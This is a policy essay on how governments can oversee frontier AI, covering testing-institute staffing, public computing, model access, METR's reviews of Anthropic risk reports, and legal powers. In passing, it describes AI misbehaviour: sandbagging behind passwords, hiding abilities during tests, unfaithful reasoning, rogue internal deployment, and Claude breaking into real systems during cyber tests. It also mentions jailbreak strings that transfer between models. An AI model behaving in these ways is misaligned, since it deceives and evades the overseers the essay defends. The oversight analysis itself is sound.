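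There appears to be no public count of how many researchers have stayed, but many of the leaders have moved on. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-creator of the institute, left the civil service in August 2024. The careers page now lists Irving as the former chief scientist and Gal as the former research director. Leung gave up her full-time role as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

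The institute has also had three directors in three years. The first, Oliver Ilott, took a more senior post in the same department. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, then became interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and government adviser who had helped set up the institute, became director in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

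These changes did less damage than they might have because the successors knew the institute or the government well, ministers kept supporting the institute's work, and the institute kept hiring.

### CAISSI: three directors lost

The American testing center has been much less stable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run it. He was out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. A department official gave a milder account in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), thanking Burns, who was still being onboarded, and saying the department had decided to move in a different direction.

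The reported reason is plausible given the politics of the time. In February the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to loosen its safeguards against autonomous weapons and surveillance. A conflict of interest would also have been a fair concern, but the department must have known Burns's employment history when it chose him. Dropping him days later suggests that someone raised a political objection or that nobody had checked properly for conflicts.

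Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned on July 20, after about three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director while keeping that job, according to The Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026). The Commerce Department said it could name a permanent successor within weeks, but in November ABC News found the post still vacant and reported that other staff had left.

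An acting director with another full-time job has little time to recruit. The center most needs people who have worked at a developer, but they have reason to hesitate if they could lose the post within days because of that past job. Because the center has stopped publishing its reports on models, researchers who join it may have no public work to show for their time there.

### Expertise and independence

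The people best able to test a frontier model have often worked for its developer. They may own shares in the company, have friends there or hope to return, and each of these conflicts of interest needs a different remedy.

**Shareholdings.** American law makes it a crime for federal employees to work on matters that affect their own financial interests. An exemption covers up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares, about a hundredth of OpenAI's average share award for a single year. A recruit from a developer therefore has to sell their shares or stay away from matters involving the company. Federal employees who sell for this reason can postpone the capital gains tax, but shares in a privately held company are harder to sell because the company may restrict sales.

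**Recusal.** A recused employee takes no part in decisions about a former employer. American ethics rules normally require this for a year. Recusal works well in a large agency that oversees many companies, but there are only about six frontier developers. A tester who can't work on one of them may lose a sixth of the possible assignments, or more if that company has the strongest models. Recusal limits a director more, because much of the job is comparing developers and setting priorities among them. A government can reasonably hire testers from developers and recuse them for a year, but choose a director who has been away from developers for longer.

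Officials who hope to join a company may treat it gently. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that these patents tended to be of lower quality. But the prospect of a private job can also encourage hard work. In a 2015 study of SEC lawyers, deHaan and colleagues found that those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement, presumably because it showed their skill. Enforcement had been weaker, however, among lawyers who left for Washington firms that specialized in defending clients against the SEC.

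AI testers are probably closer to the patent examiners, because their likely next employer is a company they test. Such moves are common in other fields. Bien and Prasad reported in 2016 that 26 of 55 cancer-drug reviewers at the FDA had left the agency, and that 15 of the 26 then worked or consulted for the drug industry. In AI, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, later joined Anthropic. So did Rishi Sunak, who as prime minister had announced the British institute after meeting the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star. ACOBA, the British committee that advised on such appointments, noted in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that he had made numerous decisions affecting the AI sector. The committee could attach conditions to appointments but could not enforce them.

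Departing staff can also take secrets with them. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG hired an inspector from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American auditors. He brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect, and a board employee who wanted a job at the firm later leaked more. KPMG reviewed some of the listed audits before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 it paid $50 million to settle the SEC's case. A developer that learned a government's test questions could prepare a model in the same way.

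A lifetime ban on joining developers would prevent much of this, but few good researchers would accept one, so a paid waiting period is a better compromise. If 20 people left UK AISI's top pay band each year, paying each of them for six months would cost about £1.5 million, a little over 2% of the institute's annual budget. The institute should also give each tester only the secret questions they need and replace some of those questions when a tester leaves.

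### Whether mission and access can make up for pay

UK AISI's recruitment shows that mission can replace competitive pay for some people, though Glenn Lockwood thought it could not. A testing body needs about a hundred of the field's many thousands of researchers, so it can succeed even if most of them would never consider the job.

The appeal weakens over time. Someone who takes UK AISI's top salary over a typical Anthropic salary gives up about $230,000 a year, not counting shares. Many people would accept that for two years, especially if the experience helped their career, but fewer would for ten, with a family and a mortgage. This fits UK AISI's experience, where recruitment has been strong but several leaders have left after a few years.

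Governments can also undermine the appeal of these jobs. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", and a few months later the US government removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. Researchers who had joined to reduce risks could reasonably wonder whether that was still their job.

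An agency that relies on its mission to recruit staff also tends to attract people who already worry about catastrophic risks from AI, which can make its findings look biased. Higher pay would bring in some people who are more skeptical, and a warning would be more convincing if they agreed with it.

### What AI agents can take over

AI agents can already do part of a tester's work. They can write test software, run thousands of attempts, sort the results and look for ways around a model's safeguards. UK AISI's misuse team builds automated attacks of this kind, some of which use one language model to attack another.

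Agents can also investigate with less guidance. In July 2025 Anthropic described an agent that looked for hidden goals that researchers at the company had deliberately trained into a model. It found the cause in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent combined the results of many attempts. Models have improved a lot since then, so the rates would probably be much higher today.

An AI agent from the company under test is a poor choice for the final judgment. Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models tend to score their own writing higher than text from other sources, even when human readers rate the two equally. A testing body should therefore use models from several developers and have people check a sample of the grades. People also have to decide which dangers to look for, run laboratory trials, handle information that can't be shared with an outside model, and defend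 the findings to a developer or a court.

Automation should reduce the number of people who run tests more than the number who design and judge them. The sample budget for repeating developers' tests includes 18 people to rerun them, at a cost of $4.5 million a year. If AI agents did half of that work, the savings could raise the pay of nine senior researchers from UK AISI's top band to the middle of Anthropic's advertised salary range, provided the government lifted its pay ceiling. The savings may not last, though, because the same agents also make good researchers more productive at AI developers, which can then afford to pay them even more.

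## How to build research and computing power outside the companies

A testing body spends most of its time on models that developers are about to release. Its staff have little time to invent a new kind of test, follow up a strange result for two years or train future recruits. Universities, nonprofits and national laboratories can do this work, but they need money and computing power that don't come from the companies they study.

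### What independent researchers add

Academics devised many of the tests that developers and governments now use. Researchers at Princeton University released SWE-bench, which measures whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects, in 2023, and developers soon advertised their models' scores on it. In the same year, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere wrote a program to find strings of characters that would make open-weight models answer dangerous requests. Many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and other closed models, whose inner workings the researchers had never seen.

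Outsiders can also check what companies say about their models, sometimes at almost no cost. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, the American licensing test for lawyers. Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT, found that this ranking was probably skewed because the comparison group included many people who had already failed the exam. Compared with a more typical group, GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile.

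Most future testers learn the field at universities, which are badly equipped for it. Stanford HAI reported in 2024 that academics with access to GPUs, the chips that run most AI, typically had between one and eight, while researchers in industry might have thousands. *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) reports that companies produced more than 90% of the notable models of 2025. Students who have never run an experiment on a large model are less useful to a government and have one more reason to join a developer.

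Academic research helps an overseer even when it duplicates developers' work, because officials can't use a result that a developer keeps to itself. The duplication is wasteful for science as a whole, and it may be common. Hyperdimensional argued in 2024 that the leading companies had already tried most of the ideas academics came up with, often on a larger scale, and were publishing less.

### University grants

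NSF is the main American source of grants for research on AI itself. It spends $700 million a year on AI researchers and research infrastructure, according to AAU (2026), an association of leading research universities.

That money is less secure than it looks. AIP, which publishes science policy news, reports that Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026, though the president had requested $3.9 billion, and that he has requested $4 billion for 2027. Even an appropriation doesn't guarantee grants. NSF awarded 8,377 grants across all fields in fiscal 2025, down 21%, according to AIMBE (2026), a society of biomedical engineers. In the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record, *AI'VE GOT A PLAN* (2026), Senator Tammy Baldwin said the administration had canceled more than $800 million in NSF grants.

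The White House has also proposed letting political appointees, rather than scientists who review each other's proposals, choose which projects to fund. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, says NSF awards will still be based on merit. But the rule would be a particular problem for research on AI developers, because a professor who embarrasses a company the government favors might reasonably worry about the next grant. A program meant to support oversight should therefore let experts choose the projects, and it should commit the money for several years at the start.

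Such a program would not have to be large. If a team with a professor, a postdoctoral researcher and two students costs about $500,000 a year, 100 teams would cost $50 million a year. That is 7% of what NSF spends on AI researchers and infrastructure, but five times CAISSI's allocation.

### The National AI Research Resource

Grants pay salaries but rarely cover much computing. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the NSCAI also supported, is meant to fill that gap. NSF started it as a pilot in January 2024. It connects researchers with computing time, data and AI models from government agencies, universities and companies.

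The pilot has supported more than 800 research projects and has over 25 partners outside government, according to NSF. GovCIO Media's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub* gave an earlier count of 500 projects and 5,000 students. The pilot's computing capacity can't be given as a simple figure because most of the machines belong to the partners, who offer a mixture of supercomputer time and credits.

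In September 2026 NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a permanent operations center, with $35 million over five years (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). The operations center will run a single website for applications, train users and coordinate the partners. The award can't pay for research or for buying computers, according to GrantExec's summary of NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

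The award is $7 million a year. According to Hyperdimensional, the task force that planned the resource estimated its full cost at $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. The United States now has a permanent office for sharing computers but has not funded the shared computers the task force planned. A separate NSF program, announced in August 2026, will put $100 million into state and regional AI computing hubs, which should add some capacity.

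The partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive (2026). Their contributions let NSF start quickly and cheaply, but free credits give researchers who study the partners the same conflict of interest they would give a testing body. The resource's official goals include research on AI interpretability, security and trust, so NSF would have good reason to reserve some publicly owned computing time for projects that examine the partners' products.

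Klosowski suggests that universities could also lend each other idle computers. The lender would give its own researchers priority, and a written agreement would set out what it gets in return, such as computing time or a share of the grant. This would cost little, but it would suit short experiments better than long ones because the computers would not always be idle.

### National laboratories

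The Department of Energy's national laboratories have the largest public computers in the United States, and outside scientists can apply to use many of them without charge. The department's computing center in Berkeley alone serves more than 10,000 researchers, most of whom study subjects such as physics, materials and the climate.

Two AI machines planned for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago would be much larger than anything academics can use today. Solstice would have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Equinox 10,000, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. The department expected Equinox in 2026. Argonne describes both systems as in the planning stages.

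Lockwood wrote that it was unclear who was paying for Solstice, where it would be located and what research it was for. The answers matter for anyone who hopes to use it for oversight. If Nvidia and Oracle pay for much of the machine, they may expect much of the time on it. The president requested $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers in fiscal 2027, which would pay for seven machines at Argonne and Oak Ridge if Congress provides it, according to the newsletter *PRESIDENT RELEASES FY 27 BUDGET REQUEST*.

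### Public AI computers in Britain and the EU

Britain has a smaller system that already works. Its AI Research Resource consists of Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. Isambard-AI cost £225 million and opened in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Zenith is a £36 million upgrade of an earlier machine, Dawn, which had 1,024 Intel chips.

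*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that researchers at 43 British universities have run 414 projects on the system. The consultants who reviewed it for the government called the speed of its construction "remarkable". Academic research gets about three quarters of the time on Isambard-AI, and companies get the rest. *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026) cites a survey in which 87% of its users said they could not otherwise have done their work. Users have a reason to praise a machine they use for free, but demand is clearly high. The machine runs at more than 90% of capacity, and some applicants have asked for ten times the time available.

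The government plans to expand the system twentyfold and spend up to £2 billion on public computing by 2030. Forecasts of how much computing researchers will need are much less reliable than the plan. Salmon reports an official estimate that demand is already 33 to 40 billion GPU hours a year, and that national facilities meet about 15% of British demand. If both figures refer to Britain, national facilities would supply at least 5 billion hours a year. Isambard-AI can supply about 48 million, so at least one of the estimates must be badly wrong or measure something else.

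The EU has spread its money over more places. Its largest public supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and cost around €500 million. The EU also supports a network of "AI Factories", which give companies and researchers computing time and advice. Britain has joined this network through a partnership with a German AI Factory, according to EPCC's *UK AI Factory Antenna represented at EuroHPC User Days 2026* (2026). These centers exist mainly to help European organizations adopt AI. They could also support independent testing, but someone would have to reserve computing time for it.

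### One public computer against one private data center

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, is the world's largest AI data center. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at the equivalent of 1,475,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each of Isambard-AI's chips contains a processor of the H100 family, so each can count as one H100. AI Tech Connect puts Isambard-AI's power at 5 megawatts.

How long a machine needs to train a model follows from a short formula:

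time = C ÷ (n × p × u)

C is the number of calculations the training takes, n is the number of chips, and p is the peak speed of one chip (about 9.9 × 10^14 calculations a second for an H100). The share of that speed the machine reaches in practice is u, about 40% in a well-run project. A common estimate for training Grok 4, a leading model of July 2025, is 5 × 10^26 calculations.

| | Isambard-AI | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
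|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity in H100 chips | 5,448 | 1,475,000 | 271 |
| Power in megawatts | 5 | 1,246 | 249 |
| Time to train a model like Grok 4 | 7.4 years | 10 days | 271 |

Isambard-AI could not train such a model in any useful time, even if it had no other users, and the newest models probably need even more computing. Switzerland's Apertus took roughly an eightieth as much computing as such a model, and Isambard-AI could train a model like it in about five weeks. But that would mean turning away hundreds of other projects to produce a model well behind the best.

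Most research that helps an overseer is much smaller. The simplest route to the British system offers up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months, enough to run four or five chips continuously, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. A larger UKRI award offers 50,000 to 150,000 hours over six months, enough to run up to 34 chips continuously.

**Studying open-weight models.** An open-weight model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) fits in the memory of two of Isambard-AI's chips, and one with a trillion parameters needs about 16. A small team can therefore run even very large open-weight models, remove their safeguards and measure what the models can do.

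Interpretability researchers record what happens inside a model as it runs and change parts of it to see the effect. They seldom need more than a few dozen chips, but they do need the model's weights, which companies keep secret for their best models.

**Designing tests.** With 10,000 GPU hours, a team could train a model of one billion parameters on about two trillion tokens (pieces of words). It could deliberately train the model to hide an ability, then see which tests detect it. A developer's finished product is less useful for this because nobody outside the company knows in advance whether it hides an ability.

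Researchers can't answer some questions with small models. A few abilities and failures may appear only in the largest models, and researchers can't tell from small ones whether a method will still work at that scale. They also can't repeat a developer's main training run to see which choice caused a problem. For that they need the developer's cooperation, and more public chips would help very little.

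A government could make oversight research possible by setting aside time on an existing machine like Isambard-AI. One tenth of its time is about 4.8 million GPU hours a year, enough for 477 of the small awards or 32 of the largest six-month ones. But neither British award includes funding, so a team that wins computing time still needs a grant to pay its staff.

### The $5 billion pledge for AI in science

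On July 22, 2026, Kratsios told the House science committee that the government would spend $5 billion to promote AI in science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money will pay for research awards, data sets and research facilities. The pledge gives a budget to the Genesis Mission, a program begun in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. Kratsios also said that total federal funding for research would fall in 2027.

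The $5 billion will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and much of it would probably otherwise have paid for other science. It is more than the $4.19 billion that all federal agencies estimated for AI research in fiscal 2025, so it must cover several years or include a lot of ordinary science that uses AI, unless the government plans to more than double its spending on AI research in a single year.

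AI for science and research on AI are easy to confuse in a budget. A chemist who uses a model to look for a better battery material wants the model to work, while a researcher on AI wants to know why it works, when it fails, and whether it behaves differently during a test. A practical way to sort projects is to ask whether the work would still make sense to a researcher with no interest in the AI itself. By that measure, most of the Genesis Mission is not research on AI.

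Some of the money could still help overseers, because a computer bought for chemistry can also run safety experiments, and a physicist who learns to use large models may later test them. But how much it helps depends on who gets time on the machines. Britain also has to decide this. One of its calls offers up to 1 million GPU hours for science that uses AI, according to the UK government's *AIRR compute opportunity*. That is 100 times the award on the simplest route, where a newcomer who wanted to test models would normally start.

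### OpenAI's proposal for a computing reserve

In May 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked congressional leaders to give the government a supply of "strategic compute". Lehane (2026) defined this as a dedicated stock of chips, data centers, energy and technical staff that could run the most advanced models whenever the government needed them.

Lehane argued mainly that governments should build secure computing capacity before they need it, because models improve within months and a data center takes much longer to build. A government that waits until it needs a new model will have nowhere secure to run it, and its defenders will still be preparing for the last generation when the next one arrives. Lehane compared this capacity to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the emergency oil stock of the United States. He also pointed to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which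 could run OpenAI's o3 model securely because it already had a suitable supercomputer.

The argument about timing is sound, and it applies to testing as well as defense. A testing body that has to find computing power after a developer hands over a model may lose weeks. The comparison with oil is weaker, because oil keeps for decades while chips lose much of their value within a few years, even if nobody uses them. A computing reserve would therefore have to run ordinary work every day and set it aside in an emergency. A government also can't use the reserve to run a closed model unless the company that owns the model agrees.

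OpenAI would gain from the plan. Government computers built to run frontier models would need models, and OpenAI sells them. Lehane's letter promotes two of the company's cybersecurity programs by name. In November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already called for a "strategic national reserve of computing power" in a statement denying that the company wanted government guarantees for its own data centers. A large public buyer would also make it safer for OpenAI's partners to build more data centers, even without a guarantee.

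Lehane named no size or price, and he wrote about using AI for national security, not about studying it. The letter cites a shortage of chips at the intelligence agencies, which would probably get access first. Congress could make the reserve useful for oversight by setting aside a fixed share of computing time for CAISSI and independent researchers, and requiring that the machines can run any developer's models as well as open-weight ones. Without those conditions, public money could leave the government more dependent on the companies it is supposed to oversee.

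### Ageing chips and the cost of renting

The usual objection to public computers, that they are out of date soon after they open, has some truth in it. The capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. When Isambard-AI opened, the largest AI data center had about 55 times its capacity, and the largest now has 271 times. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking of supercomputers in a year. Even twenty times Britain's 2025 capacity would be less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has today.

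But an old chip is no slower than when it was new. Experiments on small models need about as much computing as before, so Isambard-AI can keep running them for years. Its ability to run the largest open-weight models will decline faster, because those models need more memory as they grow. A government can also replace the chips and keep the building. According to National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell*, the upgrade from Dawn to Zenith gave Cambridge six times the performance. The upgrade cost about a sixth as much as Isambard-AI.

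Whether renting is cheaper depends mostly on how busy the machine is. The figures below are Isambard-AI's cost divided by the hours researchers use, assuming electricity at 20 pence per kilowatt-hour and £5 million a year for staff and maintenance. If the £225 million already covers some of these running costs, owning is cheaper than the table suggests.

| Useful life | Share of hours in use | Cost per chip-hour |
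|---|---|---|
| Five years | 90% | about $1.80 |
| Three years | 90% | about $2.80 |
| Five years | 50% | about $3.30 |

In recent years, renting a similar chip has cost from about $2 an hour to several times that, depending on the provider and contract length. At Isambard-AI's present level of use, owning is probably cheaper if the machine lasts five years. Hyperdimensional likewise argued that renting costs significantly more in the long run. But a computer that is idle half the time is a poor purchase, so a new testing program with uncertain demand should start by renting.

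Renting also means depending on the companies that own the data centers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell the most computing power, and each of them builds frontier models or has a large stake in a company that does. Researchers abroad also risk being cut off by the US government. In June 2026 the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, according to Olson. The ban would have stopped a British team that relied on those models, but not one running an open-weight model in Bristol.

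Most governments would probably spend the least by owning enough chips for year-round work and renting more for short peaks, such as the weeks before a major release. An overseer should have rental contracts with at least two providers, so that it never has to test a company's model on that company's own computers.

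## How to get access to models and company information

Researchers can study open-weight models on publicly funded computers, but the most capable models stay on their developers' servers. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a safety pledge with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had reportedly given UK AISI the model only after releasing it that March. The institute had the staff and money to test the model, but it got access too late to affect the release.

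CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that the US government knew more about earlier technologies because it helped to fund and develop them. Private companies developed frontier AI largely without its involvement, so a government has to negotiate for information or compel companies to provide it. Either is easier when the government knows exactly what to ask for.

### What each kind of access lets a tester conclude

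Without any special agreement, a tester with an ordinary account can use the public interface to find out what customers can get from a model. However, the company may suspend the account if the tester keeps asking for dangerous things. CSET wants the law to protect outside researchers from such suspensions.

Tests of this kind are weak evidence about rare behavior. If n runs produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 100,000 runs. A tester who does 1,000 runs has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance would take about 300,000 runs, which would cost about $50 million at the sample budget's $168 per run.

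**A version without safeguards** shows what a model can do for someone who gets around them. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers. When a model with these safeguards refuses, the tester learns that they worked that time, but not whether the model could have helped.

The tester also needs the normal version, because safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks.

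**Internal reasoning records.** Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but companies often show customers only a summary. The full record can help testers work out whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability, had a broken tool, or recognized the test and held back. But even the full record can leave out things that influenced the answer. When Anthropic researchers put hints in test questions in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time. A written plan to cheat is therefore strong evidence of cheating, but its absence is only weak evidence that the model was honest.

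**Weights.** A tester who has a model's weights can examine its internal workings and train it further. Further training is a good way to find hidden abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues showed in 2024 that when a model had been trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, training it on a few good examples often restored the ability. A developer can allow such training on its own servers without handing over the weights.

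**Training details** let a tester check whether the model saw the test questions during training, which would inflate its score. They also show whether the developer rewarded the model for reasoning that looks harmless, which would make its reasoning records less trustworthy. A tester who knows how two models' training differed can also better judge whether results for the older model apply to the newer one.

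Developers often use a new model on their own code long before they release it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study assessed the risk of "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or control. A test just before public release comes too late, because this risk begins when the company's staff start using the model.

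**Incident reports.** Companies have records of far more model behavior than any outsider could produce in tests. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some relevant transcripts, including one or more that contained a fourth case. Staff found them in August while collecting files to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. METR's involvement helped expose the gap in the company's search before METR could have read the files.

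### What METR learned from a private risk report

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. METR received a fuller version of the report than the public did. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

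The private version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. Because of these, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The overall rating stayed the same, but this finding matters a lot to an overseer. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much, the next one may not be safe, and the company will then depend more on its monitoring.

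The reviewers worked only from the report, so they couldn't check whether Anthropic had left out worse examples. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact their review. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a government should not accept such a veto.

An earlier METR review shows why access to a company's report isn't enough. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk from models automating research as very low. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report alone, but it agreed partly because of its own tests of the model.

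METR now has much more access. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again supported the company's "low" rating. But METR thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

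Anthropic's public report had described that speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain and described a factor above 2 as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

The public still can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to say when redactions affected its findings, so readers at least know that important evidence is missing.

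*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI company employees, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. METR's later reviews were critical enough to weaken the point about social ties. But the essay is right that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority, and hiring more evaluators wouldn't change that.

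### Voluntary testing agreements

Voluntary promises of outside testing go back to July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more followed in September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute on access to major models before and after release. *Major AI Firms Commit to US Government Pre-Release Model Testing* reports that both companies later renegotiated these agreements and that other developers signed new ones.

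That article calls the new arrangement "a binding requirement", which is probably wrong. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that only asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing, up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). By early August the administration had finished a voluntary framework for testing models' cybersecurity risks, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish the details. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether testers get a version without safeguards or only the version customers get.

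A government can sign a voluntary agreement in weeks, change it when the technology changes, and sometimes get deeper access than a law would require. But the company decides how much to share each time, and a developer that shares a lot takes on burdens that a less cooperative rival avoids.

### The pact of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to have strong internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor to assess them, and set up a board committee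 to read the auditors' reports. The companies also agreed to work to keep their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Trump called the pact "morally binding", so a company that breaks it faces bad publicity but no penalty. The reported terms give access to auditors, not to the government, and do not specify how much an auditor may see or who may read the findings. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing, or had promised, some of what they agreed to.

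The pact may still have encouraged some access. Anthropic mentioned it two weeks later when announcing METR's new role, though the company had committed to such access before signing. The pact also allows for its steps to become law "over time". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pact only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Amodei's description is more accurate, because a promise to hire an auditor achieves little until someone decides what the auditor must see.

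### Access through purchase contracts

A government can make access a condition of buying a model, so that a company that refuses loses the sale. The contract could require the company to let the government test a version without safeguards, report serious incidents within days, and allow time to test each update.

The sale may not be worth much to the company. In mid-2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together, the four contracts equal at most about 0.3% of the $285.9 billion that investors put into American AI companies that year. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1, which leaves those agencies little money to withhold. But government business brings prestige and other customers, so these figures understate its value to a developer.

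A government agency buying a model may want something other than safety, as the Pentagon did when it pressed Anthropic to loosen its safeguards. An agency that needs the model for its own work is also reluctant to lose its supplier over a testing dispute. Contract terms on testing should therefore be standard across the government, so that agencies don't have to negotiate them alone. Even then, the terms usually cover only the product sold, not the models a developer keeps for itself.

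### Legal powers to obtain information

Five laws matter most for access to frontier developers. They differ a lot in how much access they allow and in what happens to a company that refuses.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Production Act | Temporary, depends on renewal by Congress | $10,000 and a year in prison |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Commission can enforce since August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
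| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | In force | Court order to comply, then penalties for contempt |

The **Defense Production Act** of 1950 exists to supply national defense, and it lets the president demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony to carry it out. President Biden relied on it in his 2023 order on AI. In January 2024 his administration said it had used the act to make developers report their safety test results to the Commerce Department. That September the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finished it. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026).

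A president could use this power under the Defense Production Act again without a new law on AI. But the act's last long renewal ran only to September 2025, so the power now depends on Congress continuing to extend it. A developer could also argue in court that general safety oversight has too little to do with defense supplies. The act can serve purposes other than oversight. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its model on the Pentagon's terms.

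**The EU AI Act** gives the European Commission the strongest powers of any government over frontier models. The Commission can demand documents from a developer and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. The developer must give the evaluators access, which can include source code. The Commission can also restrict a model or order the company to withdraw it from the European market.

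By December 2026, the Commission had been able to use these powers for only four months, and it does not appear to have publicly forced any company to undergo an evaluation. The powers also apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so they largely don't cover a model that an American company uses only internally.

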